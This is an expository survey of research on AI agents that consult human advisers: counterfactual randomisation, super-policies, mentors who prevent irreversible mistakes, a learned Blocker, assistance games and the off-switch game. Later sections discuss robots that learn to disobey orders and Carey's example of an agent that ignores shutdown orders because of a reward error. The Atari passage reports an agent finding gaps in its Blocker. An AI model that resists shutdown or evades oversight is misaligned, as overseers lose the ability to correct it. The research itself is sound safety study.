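### Learning from an interrupted decision

The agents in the planning simulation knew all the probabilities. A real agent would have to estimate E[Y_x | s, x′] from data, which at first seems impossible because a patient who has taken the drug cannot go back and not take it.

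*Human-Assisted Agent for Sequential Decision-Making*, a 2017 workshop paper by Zhang and Bareinboim, describes a solution known as counterfactual randomisation. The agent observes the patient's state and the physician's decision, then stops the physician from carrying out that decision and picks a treatment at random. It records the state, the intended treatment, the actual treatment and the result. After enough patients, it can average the results for every combination of the first three. An ordinary trial also assigns treatments at random, but nobody records what the physician would have done, which in this hospital is the only clue to the patient's hidden condition.

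The idea comes from the study of bandits, single-step decision problems named after slot machines. The agent repeatedly chooses among machines with unknown payouts. In 2015 Bareinboim, Andrew Forney and Judea Pearl described bandits in which a hidden fact influences both the player's choice and the payout. Their main example is the Greedy Casino, which Bareinboim and colleagues retell in the 2026 monograph.

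The casino has discovered that its customers' choice between two machines depends on whether they are drunk and whether the machine is flashing, although the customers don't realise it. It programs the machines to detect both conditions, so that the machine a customer is inclined to play pays out 10% or 20% of the time and the other one 40% or 50%. Customers who follow their inclination win 15% of their games. The law requires a payout rate of at least 30%, so an inspector sends customers to machines at random, finds a rate of exactly 30% for each machine and reports no violation. Standard bandit algorithms do no better than choosing at random, since both machines pay equally well on average. A customer who notices which machine she is about to play, and then plays the other one, wins 45% of the time.

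In this example the adviser and the agent are the same person. The gambler treats her own impulse as evidence about facts she is unaware of. So an adviser does not need to be an expert or know the reasons for the advice.

Forney, Pearl and Bareinboim (2017), in *Counterfactual Data-Fusion for Online Reinforcement Learners*, asked how much of this an agent could learn from ordinary data. They start from the fact that the trial average for a machine is a weighted average over the players' intentions. With two machines, 0 and 1,

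E[Y₀] = E[Y₀ | 0] P(0) + E[Y₀ | 1] P(1),

where P(0) and P(1) are the shares of players who intend to play each machine. A trial gives the left-hand side. The records give E[Y₀ | 0], because a player who intends to play machine 0 and does so is just an ordinary customer. Only the last average is unknown. In the Greedy Casino, 0.30 = 0.15 × 0.5 + E[Y₀ | 1] × 0.5, so the missing number is 0.45. The same arithmetic works in the hospital, where 0.55 = 0.25 × 0.5 + 0.85 × 0.5. With two actions, then, the hospital could learn how to use its physicians' advice from its records and an ordinary trial, without interrupting anyone. To apply what it had learned, it would still have to ask the physician about each new patient.

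With more than two actions, the equation has too many unknowns to solve. Forney and colleagues describe a casino with four machines, where customers win 20% of the time when they choose a machine themselves and 40% when one is assigned at random. For each machine, the records and the trial fix only the sum, 1.4, of three unknown win rates, one for players who had intended to play each of the other machines. The actual rates are 0.3, 0.5 and 0.6, and a player needs to know which rate goes with which intention. She can find out by noting which machine she intends to play and then choosing one at random. The best policy is to play the next machine after the intended one, which wins 60% of the time.

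Records and trial results can still speed up this learning. Forney and colleagues built a bandit algorithm that combines them with the agent's own experience, and tested it in games of 3,000 rounds. In the four-machine casino, it won about 42 fewer rounds on average than a player who could see the hidden facts. An earlier algorithm that used intentions and records but no trial results won about 65 fewer. The combined algorithm also did better in a game where one machine had the highest average payout but was the best choice for only one of the four intentions. In that game it won 37 fewer rounds than the player who could see the hidden facts, while the earlier algorithm won 65 fewer.

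Zhang and Bareinboim extended the method to decisions with later consequences. In the online version of their hospital, the agents had to learn the probabilities by treating patients. The counterfactual agent averaged 79 per episode and the autonomous agent 50, compared with 49 for random treatment and 19 for the physician. Records also helped here, because whenever the agent does what the physician intended, the result has the same distribution as in the records, so they can fill in that part of the agent's estimates. The counterfactual agent settled on its final policy after 2 episodes when it started with 5,000 recorded decisions, compared with 25 episodes without them.

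### Which counterfactuals an agent can measure

Counterfactual randomisation works only if the agent can find out the intention in time and then override it. Park and Lee (2026), in *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making*, treat whether this is possible as a question about the agent's equipment and access. They point out that a counterfactual can be mathematically precise and still be impossible to sample in any experiment. Those that an experimenter can sample are called realisable. Their algorithms list the counterfactual actions that the agent's experimental capabilities support, then remove those that are redundant or certain to be inferior, without discarding the best one.

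In the hospital, the agent can measure E[Y_x | s, x′] if physicians state their decision before treatment begins and decide as they normally would. A physician who knows that a coin flip may determine the treatment might examine the patient less carefully, so the intentions recorded during learning would contain less information than those the agent sees later. Hospitals would probably hesitate to overrule physicians at random unless they had real doubts about which treatment was better.

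Some counterfactual questions cannot be answered even when physicians are willing to help. *Why Online Reinforcement Learning is Causal* (Schulte and Poupart, 2024) distinguishes what-if questions from hindsight questions. "What if we withhold the drug that the physician is about to give?" is a what-if question, and it can be answered by interrupting the physician. "This patient took the drug and got worse; would she have recovered without it?" is a hindsight question, because it takes as given a result that has already occurred. An agent does not need to answer hindsight questions to choose the next treatment.

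### Treating advice as part of the state

Once the agent has these averages, it can plan by treating the hormone level and the physician's intention together as the state of an ordinary MDP. This MDP has four states instead of two, and any standard algorithm will find the best policy. Zhang and Bareinboim prove that this works when the hidden facts are new at each visit and influence only the physician's decision, the reward and the next hormone level.

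According to the workshop paper, adding advice to the state may not be enough. If a hidden fact such as stress also affects the hormone level at the same visit, observations and advice from earlier visits can help the agent interpret today's advice. In Zhang and Bareinboim's proof example, the first visit's hormone level and advice let the agent work out exactly what the second visit's advice reveals. An agent that looked only at the present visit would lose that information.

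In such cases the agent has to plan with a POMDP. The advice is another observation in that POMDP, as Proposition 12 of the 2022 paper sets out.

### Super-policies

Statisticians have reached similar conclusions from a different starting point. In *Blessing from Human-AI Interaction*, Wang, Shi and Qi (2026) study super reinforcement learning, in which a "super-policy" uses both the features the agent observes and the action that another decision-maker recommends. Wang and colleagues prove that the best super-policy is at least as good as both the recommender and the best policy without recommendations.

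One of their examples is deep brain stimulation, a treatment for Parkinson's disease in which a device stimulates parts of the brain. The patient can switch the stimulation on and off according to how she feels, and the device can record her brain activity, but neither has the other's information. Her choices may be far from ideal, but the device can use them to learn something about her condition that is hard to measure. A human can also be the one receiving advice, as when a financial trader takes an algorithm's recommendation as one input among several.

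Wang and colleagues' agent learns from existing records, so it cannot interrupt anyone. It relies on proximal causal inference, a set of methods that use other recorded variables as stand-ins for the hidden fact. This avoids the practical problems of randomising but requires assumptions about how those variables relate to the hidden fact. The agent still needs advice after it has learned, because someone must recommend an action each time the super-policy runs.

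They illustrate the gain with a small numerical example. The agent observes S and the recommender observes U, each of which is 0 or 1 with equal probability. The reward for action A, also 0 or 1, is

R = 8(A − 0.5)(S − 0.2)(U − 0.3).

The right action is 1 if S and U are equal and 0 if they differ, so a good decision needs both facts. The recommender ignores S and recommends the action equal to U, except for a proportion ε of errors. Wang and colleagues give the average reward as 0.6 − 1.2ε for the recommender alone, 0.4 for the best policy without recommendations, and |0.7 − ε| + |ε − 0.3| for the super-policy. For several error rates this gives:

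| Recommendations that match U | Recommender alone | Agent alone | Super-policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.60 | 0.40 | 1.00 |
| 80% | 0.36 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| 60% | 0.12 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 50% | 0.00 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 0% | −0.60 | 0.40 | 1.00 |

A perfectly reliable recommender and the agent do much better together than either does alone. As in the hospital, a recommender who is always wrong is just as useful, because the agent can reverse the recommendation.

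### Advice that reflects a hidden fact and changes nothing

The row for 60% shows a gap in the argument. The recommendation still depends on the hidden fact, and hearing the recommendation should change the agent's beliefs, but the super-policy earns no more than the agent alone. The formula gives 0.4 for every error rate from 30% to 70%.

The rewards and losses in the example are larger when U is 1, so without advice the agent acts as if U were 1. It should change its action only if it becomes more than 70% sure that U is 0. A recommendation that is right 60% of the time cannot make the agent that sure, so it should not change the agent's action. For the same reason, the agent gained nothing from the physician in the first section who recommended the drug to 55% of stressed patients and 45% of the others.

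Theorem 7 therefore shows only that the agent can do without advice if the person's decision depends on nothing hidden. If the decision does depend on something hidden, the agent may or may not need advice. Zhang and Bareinboim describe advice as indispensable whenever it contains some information about the hidden state, but their theorem does not establish that, and the example above contradicts it. A simpler counterexample is a physician who prescribes less when tired. The agent cannot see the tiredness, so the decision depends on a hidden fact, but learning about the tiredness is useless if it has no effect on the patient's health.

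Wang and colleagues give the exact condition under which advice helps with a single decision between two actions, such as whether to treat a patient. Advice improves on the best policy without it if and only if, among some set of patients who look the same to the agent, the person recommends the treatment for some and not for others, and the treatment is better than the alternative for one of these groups and worse for the other. The hospital example meets this condition. Among patients with a low hormone level, the drug lowers the chance of a good result by 0.6 for those the physician would treat and raises it by 0.6 for the rest.

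This makes the view easier to test. Showing that a hospital should keep consulting its physicians requires evidence that they know something the agent doesn't, that this knowledge affects their decisions, and that those decisions differ between patients who need different treatments.

### What the causal account adds

An agent can also solve the hospital example without counterfactuals. If it has a complete model, including one of the physician, it can update its belief by Bayes' rule when it hears the advice and arrive at the same policy. For planning with a complete model, the result is therefore an instance of the old principle that more observations cannot hurt an agent that uses them well. This raises the question of what the causal theory contributes.

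One reason to use E[Y_x | s, x′] instead of Bayes' rule is that the agent needs to know less. To use Bayes' rule, it must know what the hidden facts are, how common they are, how they affect health and how the physician responds to them. To use E[Y_x | s, x′], it needs eight average rewards, one for each combination of hormone level, intention and action, along with the matching transition probabilities. The agent can measure these without knowing that mood or money is relevant. This approach also saves computation. *Characterizing the Limits of Autonomous Systems* (Zhang and Bareinboim, 2018) notes that POMDPs are hard to solve in practice, while the hospital's structure allows a much easier solution as an MDP.

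The causal account is most useful for deciding which data to collect. Both treatments have a 25% success rate in the hospital's records, but both would have a 55% success rate in a trial. An engineer using causal analysis would take this gap as a sign that something hidden affects the physicians' decisions, and could identify the missing measurement. Without that analysis, the engineer might reasonably conclude from the equal trial results that the choice of treatment didn't matter and that no further data would help.

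Schulte and Poupart think causal models add less than this when the agent learns by acting. An agent that chooses its own actions knows what caused them, so no hidden fact can influence both its actions and its rewards. Ordinary conditional probabilities then give correct answers to what-if questions. On this account, a standard learning algorithm would learn the right policy without any causal theory if it received the physician's intention as an extra input and then experimented. That seems correct, and Zhang and Bareinboim's own online agent is a standard algorithm with an extra input. Schulte and Poupart think causal models matter most when an agent learns, as the hospital's agent does at first, from the records of somebody who could see more than it can.

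Schulte and Poupart's argument assumes that an agent is aware of the causes of its own actions. This is plausible for software but less so for people. In their example, an athlete knows whether she is injured when she decides to shoot, but her coach does not. The gamblers in the Greedy Casino are unaware of what causes their choices, so what they learn is confounded even though it comes from their own games.

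### Consulting the physician without obeying

Zhang and Bareinboim's result gives a reason to collect people's opinions, but not to let them approve or correct what a machine proposes, as the phrase "humans in the loop" often suggests. Their counterfactual agent asks the physician at every visit and then does the opposite. If the hospital also let the physician veto any treatment she disagreed with, she would veto all of them, and patients with a low hormone level would be back to a 25% chance of a good result. Any case for letting people decide has to rest on something else, such as the danger of irreversible mistakes or doubt about what the patient wants.

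The result also depends on the adviser's rule staying the same. In the model, the physician's rule is fixed, and the agent's averages are correct only for that rule. A real physician would notice that the agent always reversed her decisions and that the patients got better, and she might start to recommend the treatments the agent had been choosing. If the agent kept reversing her, it would then give every patient the worse treatment until it had collected enough new data to correct its averages.

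## The view that advice is needed until irreversible mistakes can be avoided

Suppose the hospital receives a new drug that isn't in the agent's records. The old treatment yields half a point of health per visit. In one possible world, the new drug yields a full point per visit for as long as the patient takes it. In another, the first dose ruins her liver, and she gets no points at that visit or any later one. A ruined liver is a trap, because no later treatment can recover the loss. Until the agent gives the drug, its observations are the same in both worlds.

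If the treatment lasts T visits and the agent first gives the drug at visit t, it loses (t − 1)/2 points in the good world by waiting and (T − t + 1)/2 points in the bad world by ruining the remaining visits. These losses add up to T/2 for every t. An agent that never gives the drug loses T/2 points in the good world and none in the bad one, so its losses also add up to T/2. Choosing at random doesn't help. The agent has the same observations in both worlds until the first dose, so it has the same chance of first giving the drug at each visit, and its average losses still add up to T/2. Every unaided agent therefore loses at least T/4 points on average in one of the two worlds. This minimum loss grows in proportion to the length of the treatment, from 25 points over 100 visits to 250 over 1,000.

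Now suppose the agent can ask a physician who knows what the drug does. The agent is in the good world if she would give the drug and in the bad one otherwise, so one answer is enough for it to lose nothing in either world. The agent in the previous section had to keep asking because a patient's mood changed between visits, but the drug's effect on the liver doesn't change, so the physician's answer stays true. If advice matters mainly because it protects against irreversible mistakes, an agent can ask less and less as it learns which actions are safe.

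### Why the usual guarantees leave out traps

*Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) gives a version of the problem with no safe option. One of two actions earns a point at every step, the other leaves the agent forever in a state that earns nothing, and the agent doesn't know which is which. Any algorithm's regret grows in proportion to time in at least one of the two possible environments. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) calls this the "Heaven or Hell" problem.

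Many reinforcement learning algorithms nevertheless come with proofs that their average regret shrinks to zero. Some of these proofs rule out irreversible mistakes by assuming that the agent returns to the start after every episode, or that it can reach any state from any other. Others compare the agent with the best policy only from the states the agent has reached. By that measure, an agent in Hell has no regret, because nothing it could do there would earn more. Kosoy notes that algorithms designed to succeed by such a measure in a broad enough range of environments eventually enter every trap they encounter, because they keep trying actions at random.

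In a game, it is reasonable to assume that the agent can start over. *TSR* (2026) describes training language-model agents on Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player can push boxes but not pull them. Pushing a box to the right may look like progress but jam it in a corner permanently. The training method samples four attempts and selects one that avoids the corner, which works because the agent can restart the puzzle. Surgeons and spaceship operators, two of Kosoy's examples, can't start again after a mistake.

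An agent could also avoid traps by never trying anything new. *Delegative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* calls this kind of excessive caution "Bayesian paranoia" and proposes using a human advisor to avoid both paranoia and traps.

### Delegating until an action is known to be safe

Kosoy gives the agent one extra action: it can delegate, letting a mentor act in its place while it watches. The agent knows the rewards but not the dynamics. It starts with N hypotheses and assumes that one of them is true. Each hypothesis describes both the dynamics and how the mentor behaves.

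The agent uses posterior sampling to choose what to try. At the start of each fixed-length interval, it draws a hypothesis at random, weighted by current probability, and follows the policy that would be best if that hypothesis were true. It therefore tests likely hypotheses often and unlikely ones occasionally.

Before each action, the agent checks whether the mentor would sometimes take the same action in this state. It acts by itself if she would under every remaining hypothesis, and delegates to her if at least one hypothesis implies that she never would. After each step, it updates the hypotheses' probabilities by Bayes' rule and deletes any hypothesis whose probability has fallen below a threshold η. Without these deletions, a far-fetched hypothesis could block a good action for a very long time.

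The check assumes that the mentor never takes an action that destroys long-term value, and that in every state she takes a long-run optimal action with a probability above some minimum ε. Otherwise she can be mediocre. Unlike in the previous section, the agent cannot benefit from a mentor who is always wrong by doing the opposite of what she does, because here her actions take effect while the agent is learning from them.

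In the example of the new drug, suppose the physician gives the drug at one visit in ten in the good world and never in the bad one. The agent starts at 50–50 and deletes hypotheses below 1%. Whenever it samples the good world, it would give the drug, but it delegates because it cannot rule out that the physician never would. If she gives the drug even once, the agent rules out the bad world and gives the drug at every visit from then on. If she hasn't given it after 44 delegations, the probability of the good world falls below 1% and the agent stops considering the drug. In the good world, this happens about 1% of the time. So with a mentor who only occasionally does the best thing, the agent may need to delegate dozens of times instead of once, but it usually ends up treating patients better than the mentor does.

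Kosoy's general proof limits the number of delegations in a similar way. Each delegation provides, on average, an amount of information at least proportional to ηε. The agent begins with only ln N of uncertainty, so the expected number of delegations is at most of order

ln N / (ηε).

With suitable settings, total regret grows at most as the 3/4 power of the planning horizon, 1/(1 − γ), and the number of delegations grows roughly as the 1/4 power. If the horizon becomes 10,000 times as long, the bound on regret grows 1,000-fold and the number of delegations roughly tenfold. The weakness of the result is that both bounds grow with N, the number of hypotheses, and a list that covered everything that might be true of a real hospital would be enormous.

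### Why a good average is not good enough

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, do without such a list and change the objective. In their model, the payoff μ at each step is the probability of avoiding catastrophe at that step, given that none has happened so far. The chance of getting through all T steps is then the product

μ₁ × μ₂ × … × μ_T.

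A payoff of 0.999 at every step gives a product of only 0.37 over 1,000 steps. Regret is the mentor's product minus the agent's, and the aim is for total regret, not just the average per step, to shrink to zero as the number of steps T grows. The agent learns only by asking what the mentor would do. It never observes the payoffs, because people can see whether a catastrophe has happened but not how likely it was.

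Plaut and colleagues prove that even an algorithm that can ask a mentor for help has regret approaching 1 in the worst case if its questions become rare. This means it almost certainly causes a catastrophe that the mentor would certainly have avoided. Their proof draws inputs at random between 0 and 1 and divides this range into many small sections. In each section, one of two actions is perfectly safe and the other is slightly dangerous, and knowing the safe action in one section does not help identify it in the others.

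For example, suppose an agent asks 1,000 questions over a million steps, which are divided into 10,000 sections. It asks no questions in at least 9,000 sections, so it has to guess there, and it guesses wrong on about 450,000 steps. If wrong guesses carry an average risk of catastrophe of 1 in 40,000, which the construction allows, the agent's chance of avoiding catastrophe is about 1 in 77,000.

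### How transfer between similar states does the work

To rule out cases like this, Plaut and colleagues assume that the mentor's answers follow some pattern. Her policy must belong to a known class that an agent could learn by standard methods if mistakes were harmless. They also assume what they call local generalisation. If π is the mentor's policy, then for any two inputs x and x′,

|μ(x, π(x)) − μ(x, π(x′))| ≤ L‖x − x′‖,

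where L is a constant and ‖x − x′‖ is the distance between the inputs. In words, an action that the mentor would take in a similar situation is almost as safe as the one she would take here. The 2025 paper gives the example of a 3 mm and a 3.1 mm spot on an X-ray, which usually carry about the same risk of cancer. If the risk jumped at exactly 3 mm, the assumption would hold only if the agent's description of the X-ray placed the two spots far apart.

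The algorithm keeps a set of candidate policies, compares them with the mentor's answers at random moments, and gives less weight to those that predict her wrongly. This keeps the number of wrong actions small. Before acting, it also looks for a similar earlier input where the mentor took the action it is considering, and asks her if there is none within a set distance. This keeps each wrong action from being very dangerous, because the mentor took the same action in a similar situation. Plaut and colleagues prove that the total danger, which is the small number of mistakes multiplied by the small danger of each, goes to zero while the questions become rare.

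An agent in a hospital must make patients healthy as well as avoid catastrophe. In 2025, Plaut and colleagues extended the result to reward, for MDPs with infinitely many states, irreversible steps and no resets. They start the agent and the mentor in the same state, let them act separately, and compare their total rewards. If the mentor goes to Heaven and the agent to Hell, the agent's regret grows at every step from then on.

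Some of this regret comes from being in worse states than the mentor would be in, and the rest from taking worse actions in those states. The proof can bound the first part because the agent never observes the payoffs, so it behaves the same way whatever the danger is. The earlier guarantee therefore covers every danger that satisfies local generalisation, including that of straying into states the mentor would have avoided. This keeps the agent's states close to the mentor's, and its total regret is at most T + 1 times its regret in the catastrophe problem.

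If n numbers describe each state, regret and questions both grow at most as

T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)),

leaving out constants and logarithms. This is slower than T, so the agent asks on a shrinking share of steps. But the share can shrink extremely slowly. With n = 1, the bound on it halves when T becomes 16 times as large. With n = 10, T must become about 4 million times as large. Plaut and colleagues say themselves that the algorithm is not ready for practical use. It also has to measure perfectly how unfamiliar a state is, which is an unsolved problem. And whereas Kosoy's agent can come to outperform its mentor, theirs is only guaranteed to do nearly as well as she does.

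### Learning about dangers without causing them

*Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017) tested a way to protect agents from irreversible mistakes in three Atari games. A person watched the agent play a slowed-down game for four and a half hours. Whenever the agent was about to take a catastrophic action, the person substituted a safe one and the agent received a penalty. A neural network called the Blocker then learned from these decisions which actions to stop, and took over from the person for the rest of training.

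The researchers defined a catastrophe as moving the paddle close to the bottom of the screen in Pong, shooting one's own barriers in Space Invaders, and losing a life on the first level in Road Runner. Without oversight, agents caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game. With a person and then the Blocker overseeing the agents, there were none in Pong or Space Invaders, and the agents still learned to play well. In Road Runner, where the dangers were more varied, deaths fell from one in 200 frames to one in 10,000. The agent found situations in which the Blocker failed.

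For comparison, Saunders and colleagues trained agents that received the penalties without having their actions blocked. These agents never stopped causing catastrophes. In Pong, the agent learned to avoid them, gradually forgot the penalty, and had to cause more catastrophes to learn it again. This complicates the idea that an agent needs each warning only once. The Blocker had to stay in place even though the person could leave after a few hours.

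The experiment was also easier than most real tasks, because a person could prevent every catastrophe at the last moment without any skill at the game. Even so, Saunders and colleagues estimated that their method would take years of human time for other Atari games.

ReQueST, the method presented in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (2019), collects feedback on imagined behaviour instead. According to *Discovering Generalizable Spatial Goal Representations via Graph-based Active Reward Learning* (2022), the original version first learns a world model from random actions. It then generates hypothetical states, an overseer accepts or rejects each one, and several reward models learn from the answers. An overseer can therefore reject a crash that has never happened. But the world model must be able to depict a crash, and collecting its training data through random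 actions could cause a real one. The method therefore best suits environments where the initial random actions are harmless.

*Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2025) replaces the mentor with the option of doing nothing. The agent has a policy that works well on familiar inputs but may do unlimited harm on unfamiliar ones. At each step, it either follows the policy or abstains. Abstaining earns zero reward and teaches it nothing. Because similar inputs have similar results, the agent can start with familiar inputs, try slightly less familiar ones, and stop where the results turn bad. If the inputs come from a fixed distribution, the agent's average regret goes to zero.

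Liaw and Plaut prove that no algorithm can succeed if all the inputs are far from familiar, by much the same argument as for the new drug. The agent may suffer an enormous loss if it ever acts, and may miss a reward at every step if it never does. But an agent can learn without a mentor where harm increases gradually. If a tiny dose of the new drug caused slight, temporary liver damage, the agent could discover the danger by itself.

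### Mentors who do not know the traps

One objection to these theorems is that they assume a mentor who already knows how to avoid traps. Kosoy (2017), in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning with a Merely Sane Advisor*, concedes that this is unrealistic for people. The assumption also excludes an important use of AI, preventing catastrophes that people could not prevent alone. According to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's announcement *New paper* (2019), Kosoy has since developed a variant in which the agent can prevent such catastrophes.

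A partial reply is that a mentor needs to know less than an overseer who blocks actions. The overseer has to recognise every dangerous action the agent might propose. *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) points out that a mentor who takes control only has to know one safe action. For example, a physician can continue the old treatment without knowing what the new drug does.

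Plaut and colleagues instead reply that their guarantee only compares the agent with its mentor, so an agent with a careless mentor will be about as dangerous as the mentor. They suggest that where nobody can act safely almost all the time, it may be better not to use AI at all.

Neither reply addresses a mentor who is safe only in situations she created herself. Ebtekar and Cohen acknowledge that each mentor inherits the results of others' earlier actions. A physician who takes over halfway through a treatment she would never have started may not know how to proceed safely.

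### When the world changes after questions have become rare

An agent that has almost stopped asking for advice could be in danger if the world then changes. Kosoy's algorithm is poorly protected against this because it assumes fixed dynamics and never reconsiders a hypothesis it has deleted.

The algorithms of Plaut and colleagues do better because they ask whenever a state is unfamiliar, however long ago they last asked. If a new kind of patient arrives after ten years, the agent will consult the physician. But this works only if the agent can observe the change. If the manufacturer alters the drug and the patients look the same as before, the agent will treat the state as familiar and won't ask. The 2025 proof rules out such cases by assuming that the agent observes the full state. In a real hospital, avoiding traps can depend on facts the agent can't observe, and then it may need to keep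 asking, for the reasons given in the previous section.

Ebtekar and Cohen's agent responds to novelty in its whole history. Its true rewards lie between 0 and 1, but it initially believes they could be as low as −L, where L is a large number. After a long run of good rewards, it becomes confident that familiar situations are safe. When something new happens, it cannot rule out a reward as low as −L, so its estimate of future reward falls. If the estimate reaches −1, a mentor takes over until the estimate recovers. Ebtekar and Cohen prove that with a large enough L, the agent never causes any kind of event that has a simple description before a mentor has caused one of that kind.

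This protection relies heavily on mentors. Each extra bit needed to describe a catastrophe doubles the L required, and the bound on the number of emergency handovers grows in proportion to L. The agent also hands over control at random moments to learn from its mentors, though less often as time passes. With a discount factor of 0.99, the schedule in the theorem would still leave mentors in control about 70% of the time around the millionth step, and about 4% around the trillionth. No computer can run the agent exactly. The agent also treats good surprises like bad ones, which may prevent it from achieving anything its mentors could not.

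### Learning from other people's mistakes

The example of the two worlds shows that the agent needs information it cannot safely collect, but it does not show that a person has to supply that information at the time. If another hospital has records of patients whose livers failed after the first dose, training on those records can replace a physician's advice about this trap. Plaut and colleagues expect that an initial set of data could greatly improve their bounds, because their agent would no longer have to ask about every region of the state space.

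However, records are often least informative about the worst mistakes. People avoid actions they know are fatal, so examples may be rare. Confounding can also make a dangerous drug look harmless. If physicians could see which patients the drug would harm and gave it only to the others, the records would show no harm, and an agent that could not tell the patients apart might give it to everyone. Records of what people refused to do would help with both problems. The Blocker learned from such records and was reliable in two games but not in the third.

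Good records would therefore let the hospital's agent start with fewer questions, but it would probably still need to ask some. Physicians would have to be available from the first day, because a single untested treatment could do permanent harm. As the agent learned which treatments were safe for which patients, it would consult physicians less often. But the hospital could not predict when the agent would stop needing them, because a patient unlike any before might arrive at any time.

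## The view that advice is needed because the goal is the human's

Suppose the hospital's agent knows what every drug does, sees everything that affects recovery and avoids every trap. It may still not know whether a particular patient would accept constant drowsiness in exchange for a better chance of recovery. According to this view, the agent should take advice mainly because it should pursue the patient's goal, and she knows more about that goal than anyone else.

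### A shared reward that only the person knows

Inverse reinforcement learning, which infers rewards from behaviour, normally assumes that the person behaves as she would if no agent were watching. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, instead described a game for two players, which researchers now usually call an assistance game. A person and a robot both receive the reward

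R(s, a_H, a_R; θ),

which depends on the state s, the person's action a_H, the robot's action a_R, and parameters θ that describe what the person wants. At the start only the person knows θ, so the robot has a reason to watch her and she has a reason to teach it. (Delegative inverse reinforcement learning, from the previous section, tackles the same ignorance in a world with traps.)

From the robot's side, θ is hidden state. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) explains that the game reduces to a POMDP if the person's way of behaving is fixed. The robot can then update its belief about θ whenever she acts. Once it has worked out θ, it has no more to learn about it, because θ stays the same throughout the game, whereas a patient's mood in Zhang and Bareinboim's hospital is new at every visit.

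Earlier assistance games had fewer than 20 possible goals, but Laidlaw and colleagues built one in Minecraft with more than 10^400. Only the person sees the plan of the house. The person and the assistant both gain a point for each correct block and lose one for each incorrect block. A standard reinforcement learning algorithm learned to build almost nothing, since most guesses about an unknown house are wrong. AssistanceZero instead trains a network to predict the person's actions and the rewards, and uses those predictions to search for good moves.

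When AssistanceZero helped a simulated person build houses it had not seen in training, the two completed 80% of the house, and the person placed or broke 158 blocks. Working alone, the simulated person completed 71% and placed or broke 200 blocks. Real participants also needed fewer actions with the assistant's help, and rated it nearly as helpful as an expert human. In one game, the assistant built the walls too high. After the player broke one block, the assistant worked out the right height and removed the other extra blocks.

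This assistant has finished training, but it still has to watch the player in every game because every game has a new house. It is harder to say what happens when the goal stays the same for longer, and most of the debate concerns a much smaller game.

### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models a robot that is considering one action but is uncertain of its value, U, to a person. The robot can act at once, switch itself off for a value of 0, or defer by announcing the action and letting the person either allow it or switch the robot off.

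Suppose the action is worth +1 with probability 0.6 and −1 with probability 0.4. Acting at once is worth 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. A person who never errs allows the action when it is good and stops it when it is bad, so deferring to her is worth 0.6. If she makes the wrong choice with probability e, deferring is worth

0.6(1 − e) − 0.4e = 0.6 − e,

which beats 0.2 only while e is below 0.4.

More generally, if the action is good with probability p, where p is at least 0.5, acting is worth 2p − 1 and deferring is worth p − e. Deferring pays while e is less than 1 − p, and with a person who never errs the gain is exactly 1 − p:

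| Probability that the action is good | Act at once | Defer to a person who never errs | Gain from deferring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

A robot that is 99% sure should defer only to someone who is wrong less than 1% of the time, and a robot that is completely sure gains nothing from deferring to anyone.

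Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that deferring to a perfectly rational person is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better if the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad. As with advice about hidden facts, this is because information cannot hurt an agent that uses it well. Deferring helps because the person's choice depends on U. If lightning sometimes switched the robot off, waiting to see whether it struck would have no benefit.

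They also let the person err more often when less is at stake. If the robot's belief about U is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², its gain from deferring is

σ² E[π′(U)] − |μ| Pr(C).

Here π(U) is the probability that the person allows an action of value U, π′ is its slope, and C is the event that she overrules the robot's best guess. The first term is large when the robot is uncertain and her choices depend strongly on the action's value. The second is what the robot would expect to lose if she overruled it at random. A self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't offer the child an off switch, because the car is fairly sure what to do and the child's choices are weak evidence of whether it is right.

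In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence. A designer might add more uncertainty to make the robot defer more, but in the simulations this made the robot less useful.

### Agents that have learned the goal

Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, accept that a robot will stop deferring as it learns, and think it should. In their model, a person gives an order in every round. The robot uses all the orders so far to estimate θ, then either obeys or does something else. If the person sometimes gives bad orders, the best such robot does better on average than one that always obeys. As its estimate approaches the truth, it obeys only optimal orders. The worse the person's orders, the more the robot can eventually gain by disobeying, but the more slowly it learns.

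This depends on the robot considering the right kinds of goal. Milli and colleagues assume that the reward is a weighted sum of features, with weights θ. For a patient, the features might be health, alertness and cost. If the robot's features leave out alertness, it may interpret her refusal of a sedating drug as a mistake. In their simulations, robots with missing features obeyed too little and sometimes did worse than if they had always obeyed. Robots with irrelevant extra features obeyed more than necessary but still learned the right goal. Milli and colleagues therefore recommend including too many features rather than too few.

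They also propose a check in which the robot obeys the first ten orders, say, and then works out how many of them it would have followed if each had been its first. If it would have refused many, it probably lacks a feature and should keep obeying.

Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, objects that a robot can pass this check with a broken model. For example, a robot might treat a good action and a bad one as the same action, and always carry out the bad one. It would predict the person's orders perfectly, pass the check and then do the wrong thing indefinitely.

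Carey's main example is a programming error. An agent can take a safe option worth 1 or a risky one worth 2 − 52θ, where θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability. The risky option is worth either 2 or −50. There is a one in ten chance that the programmers wrote 2 + 52θ by mistake. An agent with this error expects at least 2 from the risky option whatever θ is, so it always takes that option, even when ordered to shut down. In 5% of cases the agent has the error and θ is 1, and the resulting −50 lowers the expected total by 2.5. The best possible result in the other cases is 2, so the expected total is negative whatever the person does.

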